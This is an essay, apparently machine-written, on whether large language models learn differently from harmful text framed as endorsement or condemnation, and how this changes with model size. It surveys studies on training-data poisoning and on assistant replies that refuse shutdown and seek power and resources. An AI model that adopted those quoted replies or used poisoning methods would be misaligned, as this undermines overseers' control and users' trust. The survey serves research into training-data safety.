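# Does sensitivity to an author's stance grow with language model size?

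## Stance, frames and model size: what the question asks

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large collection of it, and some of that text contains harmful statements that its developers would not want it to repeat. Usually a writer is asserting, quoting, recording or arguing against such a statement. A text's *stance* is its author's attitude toward what it contains. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns different things from the same harmful words under different stances, and whether this changes as models grow.

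Take a mildly harmful claim, that three beers won't affect your driving, and put it in four texts:

- Endorsed: "Three beers won't affect your driving. I drive home from the pub every Friday and have never had a scratch."
- Quoted: "'Three beers won't affect your driving,' the barman told him, and went back to the glasses."
- Reported: "Of the drivers who answered the survey, 14 per cent agreed that three beers won't affect your driving."
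- Condemned: "It is a myth that three beers won't affect your driving, and traffic police see the results every weekend."

All four texts contain the same six words but differ in their *frame*, the words around a harmful passage that signal its author's stance or its speaker. A person who read all four would learn that people make the claim, but only the endorsed text would do much to persuade them of it. It is less obvious what a model would learn. Suppose developers train one copy of a model on each text, and a user then tells each copy that he has had three beers and asks whether he can drive home. The copies might all answer alike, or the copy trained on the condemned text might give the safest answer.

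Philosophers of language call part of this contrast the difference between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gathered pairs of this kind from existing datasets, such as a social media post describing the Covid vaccine as an experimental gene therapy and a reply that repeats the phrase to call it inaccurate. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation included both real posts and replies written by recruited participants. Over 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the reply and the original averaged 3.44 words. Rebuttals tend to repeat only fragments of the original, so an experiment on frames has to be designed to keep the whole passage the same in each frame.

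Text that discusses harm without promoting it is common. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into safe pages, "toxic" pages that promote harm, and "topical" pages that report, study or criticise it. Toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1% of the web collections they examined, and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. Many topical pages, such as a guide to recovery from addiction, contain no harmful passage, so the topical share overstates how much text repeats harmful words in order to reject them. A developer still has to decide whether to keep topical pages, and they are hard to tell apart from toxic ones. Most of the harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged as toxic only reported someone else's hateful or violent conduct.

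There are three competing views of what a model learns from such text. The first is that small models learn the words whatever the frame, while larger models also learn who is speaking and with what attitude. The second is that larger models learn reusable harmful content more efficiently from any frame, including condemnation. The third is that size matters less than the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a model to improve.

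### What training does with a sentence

A model handles text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that does come next. The usual penalty, or *loss*, for a passage of n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

The loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. After each batch of text, the program changes the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its forecasts, in the direction that lowers the loss. *Model size* means the number of parameters.

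That formula has no term for whether a token is harmful or a speaker is unreliable. The frame enters only as context. Training on the condemned text raises the probability of "three beers won't affect your driving" after the words "It is a myth that". Training on the endorsed text raises it at the opening of a cheerful post. The dispute is about spillover, meaning how far the change after "It is a myth that" carries over to contexts without those words, such as a reply to a user who wants to drive home. The position of the condemnation also matters. The model predicts from left to right, so if the condemnation came after the claim, the model would predict the claim before any sign of disapproval appeared.

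*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of this process, and runs over billions or trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. It produces a *base model*, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which can be tiny. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 passages of about 140 characters each, to see which features of writing about animal welfare would shift the models' preferences. They used base models because assistant training would have added its own influence on the attitudes they wanted to measure. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so it is the natural way to test frames, but a hundred short passages may not affect an already pretrained model the same way they would if they were scattered through its pretraining text.

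### Knowing the words and saying them

A model can gain *knowledge* of the content of the condemned text about beer: that some drivers believe the claim, how they phrase it, and that the police disagree. Separately, it can acquire a *tendency* to make the claim itself without being asked. Only the tendency is plainly a harm, because the knowledge has uses. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that developers build classifiers on top of language models, and that such a classifier may need to know harmful language in order to catch it. Their paper also shows how much a frame can matter. "They should all be killed" sounds vicious alone and harmless after "I launched experiments with a bug in them."

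Many tests do not separate an author's stance from the topic. If a trained model gets better at predicting text on a topic, it may only have become familiar with the vocabulary. Brazilek and Dunn avoided this problem by using 50 questions, each with two prepared answers that reach opposite conclusions in nearly the same words (their topic vocabulary overlap averaged 0.94, where 1 is identical). They then checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability. Before any fine-tuning, both of their models already assigned a higher probability to the answer in favour of animal welfare on 48 of the 50 questions, so much of the effect of fine-tuning was to preserve or weaken an existing tendency. Similarly, the rate of bad answers after training on harmful text means little without the rate in a comparable model that never saw the text.

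Another pair of abilities is easy to confuse. *Reading stance* is recognising the frame of a text in the prompt. An experimenter can test it by showing the model one of the four beer texts and asking whether its author agrees with the claim. Gligorić and colleagues ran a test of this sort on GPT-4, which mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation, though GPT-4 is now several generations old. A frame in the prompt can also change what a model does next. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed the same eight harmful answers in prompts, either as examples of a model's own earlier conduct or as documents from a third party, and then asked the model ordinary questions. Results for the two layouts differed by 30 to 32 percentage points.

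*Learning by stance* means that training on the same passage in different frames changes a model differently. It is measured after training, when the passage is no longer in view and only the changed parameters remain. A model might label all four beer texts correctly when it sees them and still give the same bad advice after training on any one of them, because training rewards accurate prediction of the next token, not correct labels. Good reading may help learning by stance or may make no difference to it, so evidence about reading cannot settle the question, although it is much easier to collect.

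### Three measures of sensitivity

Learning by stance needs at least three copies of a model: one trained on the endorsed version of some harmful passages, one on the condemned version, and a control trained on no such text. Write E, C and N for the rates at which these copies then behave harmfully, for instance the share of replies telling the man with three beers that he can drive. Then

stance gap = E − C

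leakage = C − N

leakage share = (C − N) / (E − N).

The gap is the difference that the frame made. Leakage is the harm that remains despite the condemnation. The share is leakage divided by E − N, the whole rise that endorsed text causes, so 1 means the frame made no difference and 0 means it prevented the whole rise. Gap and leakage always add up to E − N, so both can grow at once if the rise itself grows.

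The figures below are invented to show how this can happen.

| | Small model | Large model, case A | Large model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (N) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After endorsed text (E) | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| After condemned text (C) | 28% | 50% | 82% |
| Stance gap | 2 points | 40 points | 8 points |
| Leakage | 18 points | 40 points | 72 points |
| Leakage share | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

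From the small model to case A, the gap grows from 2 points to 40 and the leakage share falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which supports the view that larger models learn the author's attitude. But larger models also seem to take more harm from any frame, since leakage itself rises from 18 points to 40. Both views are right about the same model, so the claim that sensitivity grows with size can't be tested until someone specifies the measure.

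Case B shows that the gap in particular can mislead. The large model distinguishes between frames no better than the small one, and nine tenths of the effect still remains despite the condemnation. The gap is nevertheless four times as large, because the large model learns more from everything. The share is therefore a better measure of whether a model tells frames apart. A developer deciding whether to leave condemning pages in the training data has more reason to watch leakage, because users are affected by the absolute amount of harm.

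The share also has weaknesses. When endorsed text barely changes a model's behavior, the denominator is close to zero and a few replies can change the result substantially. The share is above 1 if condemned text does more damage than endorsed text, and below 0 if condemned text leaves the model better behaved than the control. Because rates cannot exceed 100%, a large model that has reached that limit on endorsed text will show a smaller gap than it otherwise would. The same formulas apply to the quoted and reported versions, with their rates in place of C.

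Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on computer code. The model wrote insecure code in 83.3% of its outputs after training on insecure code presented as correct, 76.7% after training on the same kind of code under labels such as "DO NOT USE", and 10.0% after training on secure code. The stance gap is therefore 6.6 points, the leakage 66.7 points and the leakage share 0.91. Every output of the model trained on warnings also carried the warning label, and the rate counts labelled and unlabelled insecure code alike. Enkhbayar tested no model above 3 billion parameters and calls the effect of scale unknown.

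### Size, and what grows with it

"Larger", like "sensitive", needs a careful definition, because developers with more computation available usually increase both a model's parameters and the number of tokens it is trained on. Pretraining takes computation of roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split between the two, and concluded that tokens should double whenever parameters do. Under that rule, a model twice the size is also trained on twice the text, which takes four times the computation.

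Before 2022, developers tended to train on about 300 billion tokens regardless of model size. Later teams broadly confirmed the equal scaling, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), but did not always follow it. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) reports that recent training runs, including Llama 3's, used ten times as many tokens as the rule recommends. Comparing off-the-shelf small and large models may therefore confound size with the amount of training data, to a degree that depends on who built the models and when.

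The mix of training data can by itself produce a trend with model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and kept the planted text at a fixed share of the total. At a share of 0.001%, the planted claims moved the smallest base model's preferences by 3.0 points and the largest one's by 11.2. But the largest model was also trained on twenty times as much planted text, about 520,000 tokens against 26,000, all drawn from 40 short questions and answers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the largest model was more easily influenced or had just been trained on the claims more often. At a share of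 0.1%, the difference nearly vanished (18.6 points against 19.0).

One remedy is to train models of every size on the same data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia*, training eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. Larger models still use more computation, and smaller ones see far more tokens per parameter, over 4,000 for the smallest against 25 for the largest. That could matter here because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) presents experiments in which a model's sensitivity to planted gibberish and language switches depended on how far its training had progressed as well as on its size. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, so an experimenter can at least compare sizes at several stages.

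Fine-tuning models of different sizes on the same passages gives them equal exposure to those passages but doesn't remove differences in their earlier training. Brazilek and Dunn's two models, one of about 1 billion parameters and one of about 7 billion, came from different companies and had different architectures. Stating claims with certainty rather than hedging them shifted the smaller model's preference score by 0.192 and the larger model's by 0.013. The larger model's smaller shift may be due to its size, its earlier training, or a set of passages too small to move its score.

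No published study seems to have pretrained models of several sizes on the same harmful passages in different frames. Graf and colleagues' experiment comes closest, with five model sizes. But the versions of its planted text differ only in layout, from a labelled exchange between user and assistant to plain paragraphs, and every version endorses the claim.

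## The case that larger models learn the author's attitude with the words

People write most of the text that language models train on, and their attitudes affect the words they choose. A model that can infer an author's attitude from the words so far will predict the next word better, so training on prediction alone favours learning to do this. But the improvement is small, so a model should learn it only after vocabulary and common phrases, and only if it has parameters to spare. On this view, larger models should therefore be more likely to learn it.

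The argument then needs one more step, because a model can use an author's attitude to predict text without learning by stance. The larger model must also associate a condemned claim with the people who condemn it, and so become no more likely to make the claim itself.

### What a model gains by tracking the speaker

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the general argument with an unfinished sentence that introduces the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so knowing what people usually believe is little help in predicting the rest of the sentence. A good prediction requires some idea of what else a person with that belief would think.

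Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each written by a single unnamed author. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both, contradictions included. He trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's models) on the articles without author labels. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he fixed the starting state at the average for one type, 89% of the propositions the network generated were ones that type believed.

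The size of the gain depends on how much the attitude changes the words. Suppose a slur might come next in a set of texts, half of them hostile to the people it targets and half condemning such hostility. The slur follows in 20% of the hostile texts and 5% of the condemning ones. A model that ignores the attitude can at best predict the average, 12.5%. The table gives the average loss per prediction in bits (base-2 logarithms); one bit is 0.69 on the scale of the earlier loss formula.

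| Frame | Slur comes next | Loss when predicting 12.5% | Loss when tracking the frame | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Condemning | 5% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Both together | 12.5% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

So tracking the frame saves about 0.04 bits per prediction. A model that starts out giving the slur one chance in a thousand would save about 0.70 bits, or eighteen times as much, by learning the 12.5% average and ignoring frames. That is the reason to expect models to learn the word before the attitude. The saving from tracking the frame also shrinks when one frame dominates, falling to about 0.013 bits if nine texts in ten were hostile.

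An author usually keeps the same attitude for a whole document, so one inference about it can improve many predictions. If the inference lowers the loss by 0.04 bits on each of fifty words, the total reduction is 2 bits. This favours a general representation of the author's attitude over a separate rule for every slur, and it is probably the strongest point in the argument.

However, a model that only detects "It is a myth that" a few words back reduces its prediction loss as much as one that infers what the writer believes, so the reduction doesn't require the model to represent an attitude. The two models would differ on an unfamiliar frame, such as irony, where no stock phrase reveals the attitude.

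### Whether this takes a large model

Small networks can learn an attitude when it matters enough for prediction. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a single-layer recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favourable. The unit's value predicted whether the star rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network never saw a rating. Forcing the unit to an extreme set the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The network still made serious grammatical mistakes.

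Whether a reviewer liked the product affects a large share of the words in a review, far more than an author's attitude to one harmful sentence affects on a long web page. The case for size therefore depends on small improvements in prediction, and on whether larger models are better at learning patterns that seldom help.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, studied how much language models rely on shared words when judging pairs of texts. They fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do fairly well by answering yes whenever the two texts share their words. This shortcut fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. They measured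 reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on pairs where it gives the right answer minus accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one, so a higher score means heavier reliance.

| Task and model | Smaller, 1 pass over the data | Larger, 1 pass | Smaller, 6 passes | Larger, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow? BERT | 93.7 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| Does it follow? RoBERTa | 89.7 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
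| Same meaning? RoBERTa | 84.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| Same meaning? ELECTRA | 71.8 | 74.5 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| Can the text answer the question? ELECTRA | 37.1 | 18.1 | 35.9 | 18.8 |

Larger models relied on the shortcut much less when judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a text answers a question. Size made no consistent difference on paraphrases. Longer training often reduced reliance on the shortcut as much as size did. Five more passes through the training data lowered the smaller BERT's reliance from 93.7 to 18.5, while moving to the larger BERT lowered it only to 63.5. The models adopted the shortcut early and dropped it later, as the argument from small savings predicts. Ordinary test accuracy barely reflected these changes. Between the two sizes of RoBERTa after one pass, accuracy rose by 1.9 points while reliance on the shortcut fell by 71.

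Bandel and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference in the pretrained models. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then compared larger and smaller models on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The larger models did 4 to 8% better on the probable sentences and 15 to 33% better on the improbable ones. This is fair support for the idea that added capacity goes mostly to rare patterns.

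The shortcut of going by shared words matters for stance because a condemned passage may differ from an endorsed one by only a few words, and a model using the shortcut would treat them alike. Still, these models learned from labelled pairs to judge texts they were given, which is closer to recognising an author's stance than to letting that stance affect what they learn from a text. Tests of how well larger models classify toxic text have the same limitation. The comparison also covered only two sizes of each model, both very small by current standards.

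### What a model does with the speakers it can tell apart

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that language models group speakers into "personas", one for those who tend to tell the truth and another for those who do not. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that often attract false ones. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it above 39%.

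The training questions did not contain the facts needed for the test questions. Joshi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning selected a truthful persona that the model had already learned, and a fifth of the available questions was enough to do this. The gain was much weaker on a second set of misconceptions, where human judges scored the model at 54% before fine-tuning and 59% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered the score there too, to 31%.

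To see where a persona might come from, Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer model from scratch on equations, each labelled with its speaker. Every arithmetic symbol had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The model then extended a speaker's habit to a symbol it had never seen that speaker use. In another version, each speaker was truthful about different symbols, and the model did not extend habits in this way. So a very small model can learn in a way that depends on the speaker, at least when a label names the speaker and the speakers fall into groups. Real authors are harder to identify, and the study did not compare model sizes.

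Just before the arithmetic model answered, simple classifiers could recover the true answer from its internal state with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79 to 96%, whether or not the speaker was truthful. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation with 24 to 48% accuracy. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the speaker.

This weakens the view, because tracking speakers affected when the model used the false content but did not stop the model from learning it. A model that handled harmful text this way would keep the knowledge, and condemned text would leave its behavior unchanged only if it answered users in the role of someone who condemns the claim. The role it takes can depend on the prompt. Andreas cites tests in which language models answered 38% of misleading questions truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% when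 the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. With the standard prompt, the larger models were wrong more often than the smaller ones, though Joshi and colleagues note a later finding that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size.

Research on implicit meta-learning, in which models learn more from text that shows signs of reliability, tests more directly whether a speaker's credibility affects what a model learns.

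### Which training texts contribute to an answer

All this leaves open what large models learn from particular texts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approached the question by starting from an answer and estimating which training texts had made it more likely. The direct method would be to retrain the model with one extra copy of each candidate text, which nobody can afford. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

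influence of text z on answer a ≈ ∇log p(a) · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z).

Here ∇log p(z) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the text more likely, and ∇log p(a) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it corrects for directions in which parameters move easily. The influence is positive when learning the text would also make the answer more likely. For models with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. They compared models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most answers, they scanned at least 10 million pretraining passages.

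In one of the answers, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One concerned Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal does not want its crew to leave, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages had few words in common with the answer but shared its theme of wanting to survive.

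The same contrast appeared for mathematics, for programming and across languages. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two answers, and their influence grew with model size. For simple facts, such as the index used to measure inflation, the small model's most influential passages were often relevant too.

The paper's best evidence for this view comes from a reply in which the assistant, persuaded by a user to give false information, said that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. The small model's 50 most influential passages all contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's were political satire, fake news articles and parodies. Satirists don't mean what they write, and only the larger model seems to have connected one insincere text with others.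 However, satire also has its own vocabulary and style, so the model may have recognised the genre without grasping the author's attitude.

The comparison has weaknesses besides the age of the models. Grosse and colleagues chose the queries and describe their results as qualitative. They usually set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and that filter favours broader resemblances. Influence functions also estimate the effect of a small change to an already trained model, so they can miss how an ability formed.

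In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact and one without them. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences for test items that only the full model got right. For the best-recovered pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it, but the figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. In their Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned just one of its two names, such as Paris without France. The top sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the pattern or fact being tested.

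Their models were all smaller than Grosse and colleagues' smallest, and they trained each with a single random seed. Some of their results fit a trend towards abstraction, with more loosely related sentences appearing for reflexives at larger scales. But model size and training data grew together, so the trend can't be attributed to either one alone.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a different estimator. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, they avoided H by adding small random changes to the parameters and recording which losses rose and fell together. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, this method linked words to their translations ("She" and "elle") and to related terms ("objectives" and "motives"). So links based on meaning can be found with fewer than 52 billion parameters and without Grosse and colleagues' approximation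 of H. But Kreer and colleagues show these links at only one model size, so their results don't settle whether the links grow with size.

### Shared meaning and shared attitude

Even a perfect measure of influence would leave the objection that a text can share a subject with an answer while its author takes the opposite attitude to that subject. A model that generalises by theme could therefore learn more from condemnations of a subject than a model that only matches words.

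Grosse and colleagues' own results contain a case of this. Asked about its goals, the assistant replied that it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against humans. For the smallest model, a highly influential passage came from a page about Minecraft servers and mentioned surviving and defending yourself against hostile players. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. One of them argued that a robot told to fetch coffee might disable its off switch or kill anyone who interfered, and urged computer scientists to take the danger seriously. Its estimated influence was 0.088, meaning that one more copy of this warning would make the assistant's power-seeking reply about 9% more likely.

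A defender of the view could reasonably reply that warnings may have topped the list because there was little else on the subject, since few people have written sincere first-person statements of an AI's plan to seize power. The ranking doesn't show how much influence a text endorsing such a plan would have had. The way the estimates are calculated may also favour subject over attitude. Sindlinger and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Kowal and colleagues that standard influence scores tend to pick out texts related to a query's general concepts and miss the specific trait under study.

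Another finding suggests that a model can grasp a theme without grasping its finer relations. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences about a fictional country whose first president was named Zorald Pfaff. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, their influence fell to about what the name alone would produce. In the largest model, reversing the order of the English and Mandarin text in translations also sharply reduced the influence of the same sentences. Grosse and colleagues caution that their method may miss slower kinds of learning. They could have used it to compare endorsed and condemned versions of one claim across their four model sizes, but they report no such test.

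## The case that larger models take harmful content from any frame

An article can condemn a recipe and still print it. Suppose a school newsletter complains: "In a stupid and messy prank, pupils mixed two parts cornflour with one part water, dyed it green and poured it into a teacher's shoes." Readers learn how to make green slime even if they share the writer's disapproval. On the view that frames matter little, a language model learns the recipe too, and a larger model learns it from fewer readings and can do more with it.

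The training loss is a good starting point for this view. Suppose a model gives each of ten ratios of cornflour to water a 10% probability. Learning the right one saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whenever the sentence comes up. The model would save the same amount by learning the ratio from a craft book that recommended the slime, and knowing that the writer disapproves doesn't help to predict the ratio. In the earlier example of the slur, tracking the writer's hostility saved about 0.04 bits.

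Condemning an act can even imply that the instructions for it work. "It is a myth that three beers won't affect your driving" denies a claim, but a writer who calls a prank stupid and messy implies that the mixture used in it works. A model that tracked the writer's attitude perfectly would still have no reason to treat the recipe as inaccurate.

The view applies only to texts that repeat enough of the harmful content to be useful, and many condemnations don't. The rebuttals that Gligorić and colleagues collected mostly repeated short fragments, and an editor who disapproves of a recipe can leave out the quantities.

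### How memorisation grows with size

The best-known measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes. They gave the models the openings of passages from the Pile, and counted a passage as extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, they tried the same passages on GPT-2 models, which had trained on other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

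However, that sample deliberately over-represented strings that appear many times in the Pile. In a random sample, the largest model completed 7% of long passages and the smallest 4%, a modest difference for 48 times the parameters. A GPT-2 model that was not trained on the Pile completed 2%, so some of these completions are guesses. Carlini and colleagues also found that models of these sizes rarely memorise text they see only once. None of them would probably memorise a recipe from a single newsletter word for word, but the view doesn't depend on exact copying, since a paraphrased recipe works just as well.

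*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) extended the comparison to 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Memorisation again rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Code and other rigidly structured text made up most of what many of the models memorised, but the share of ordinary prose grew with size, from 5.5% to 8.6% between the Pythia models of 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and from 21.9% to 28.1% between the OpenLLaMA models of 3 billion and 13 billion. Since most condemnations are ordinary prose, this supports the view that larger models take harmful content from any frame.

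Memorisation rates differed much more between model families than between model sizes. They varied by up to 100 times, mainly because of the training data, according to Chen and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues also found that the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, trained on a partly different collection with duplicates removed, memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. So size predicts memorisation well only among models with similar training data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes one such pair, in which a model with 1 billion parameters memorised less than one with 3 billion trained in the same way.

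### How many exposures a passage needs

Larger models also memorise faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of text, and counted how many passes through the text each model needed to predict 90% of the tokens correctly. The larger models needed fewer passes and forgot less during training. A model of 355 million parameters memorised nouns and numbers well before verbs and adjectives. A model that read the newsletter would then tend to learn the recipe before the disapproval, because the method is mostly in words like "two", "cornflour" and "water", and the disapproval is in words like "stupid" and "messy". The parallel is loose, since "myth" also expresses the disapproval and is a noun.

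This speed doesn't seem to depend on understanding the text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorise sequences faster even when the sequences have no statistical structure. It estimates a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, or roughly 60 to 125 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues' 2024 finding that a model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size. If memorising doesn't require understanding, there is little reason to expect a disapproving frame to slow it down.

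In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give the best recent explanation of why size helps. They pretrained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare the positions of two tokens in a hidden ordering. The examples ranged in frequency from about a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they learned the underlying rule, since they also did well on held-out examples.

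Small models learn less from rare examples because updates from ordinary text soon overwrite what they learned, so they must start again at the next exposure. A larger model has spare parameters, so it keeps more of what it learned and builds on it the next time. When Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but spaced them further apart, the models learned less. They also compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that the artificial task needed. The two often conflicted in a model of 20 million parameters but were almost unrelated in a model of a billion.

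Applied to harmful text, this suggests that exposures in different frames could add up. A larger model might still retain something of the newsletter's recipe when it reaches a forum post that recommends it. But the same mechanism should also help a larger model to learn rare patterns that involve the frame. In the simplified mathematical model that Huang and colleagues analyse, each feature of a task has a utility:

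utility = how often the task appears × how much of the answer the feature accounts for.

A model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. The recipe has far higher utility than its link to a disapproving author, so a growing model should learn the recipe first and the link later. Leakage of harmful content from text that condemns it would then rise with model size over some range and might fall beyond it. This is an extrapolation, since Huang and colleagues tested neither recipes nor frames.

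Larger models usually train on more text, which works against memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted chosen passages up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the whole collection. Models memorised a password better when it appeared once in the smaller collection than when it appeared once in the larger one. They could also forget inserted passages that stopped appearing. A developer who increases parameters and data together might therefore see little change in what a model keeps from one rare article. However, much harmful text becomes more common as a web collection grows.

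### Acting on what a text describes

Text that condemns bad conduct usually describes it without demonstrating it. Such text can change what a model does only if the model turns a description seen in training into behaviour when that description is not in the prompt. Researchers call this *out-of-context learning*.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The training text included no examples of these chatbots' replies. The models were then given a chatbot's name and a question, and had to reply as that chatbot would. When each description had a single wording, repeated many times, the largest model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% for a model without this fine-tuning, a difference Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. When the training text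 had 300 paraphrases of each description and example replies from other chatbots, scores rose with model size.

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) used the same four sizes of GPT-3, but its descriptions conflicted with a pattern of examples. In one version, the fine-tuning text contained profiles of teachers in which 80% of the Europeans were men. It also stated that nearly all teachers in one European country, which did not appear in the profiles, were women. Meinke and Evans then measured how much these statements raised the log-odds that the model would describe a teacher from that country as a woman. The table gives the results of both experiments.

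| Size of GPT-3 model (parameters) | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots: accuracy in acting on descriptions | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| Teachers: shift from the statements alone | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Teachers: shift when other statements match the examples | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

If the chance of a female teacher starts at 20%, a shift of 0.31 raises it to 25% and a shift of 0.52 to 30%. A model that simply believed the statements would put it at about 90%. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, but concluded there was no clear trend with size. The third row stays flat as the number of parameters grows more than 400-fold. Two Llama-2 models, from another developer, shifted more than any GPT-3 model, but the 7-billion-parameter model shifted more than the 13-billion-parameter one (1.46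 against 0.99).

The rise in the chatbot scores should also be partly discounted. The smallest model got most of its 10% by repeating a stock sentence that the training text had spelled out, and no GPT-3 model answered in German on this version of the test. Larger models were also better at the tasks when the instructions were in the prompt, so part of the rise reflects general ability. Even the smallest models, given enough data, could recall the descriptions when asked, but the ability to act on them grew with size.

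The two experiments are compatible if size helps a model act on a description that nothing contradicts, but adds little when the description conflicts with a habit. An assistant trained on many examples of safe replies is closer to the experiment with the teachers. Meinke and Evans tested this case directly by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B Chat on refusals to give medical advice, together with statements that it should advise on certain body parts. The statements made advice slightly more likely, but Meinke and Evans say the effect would matter little in practice. They could not run the test across model sizes.

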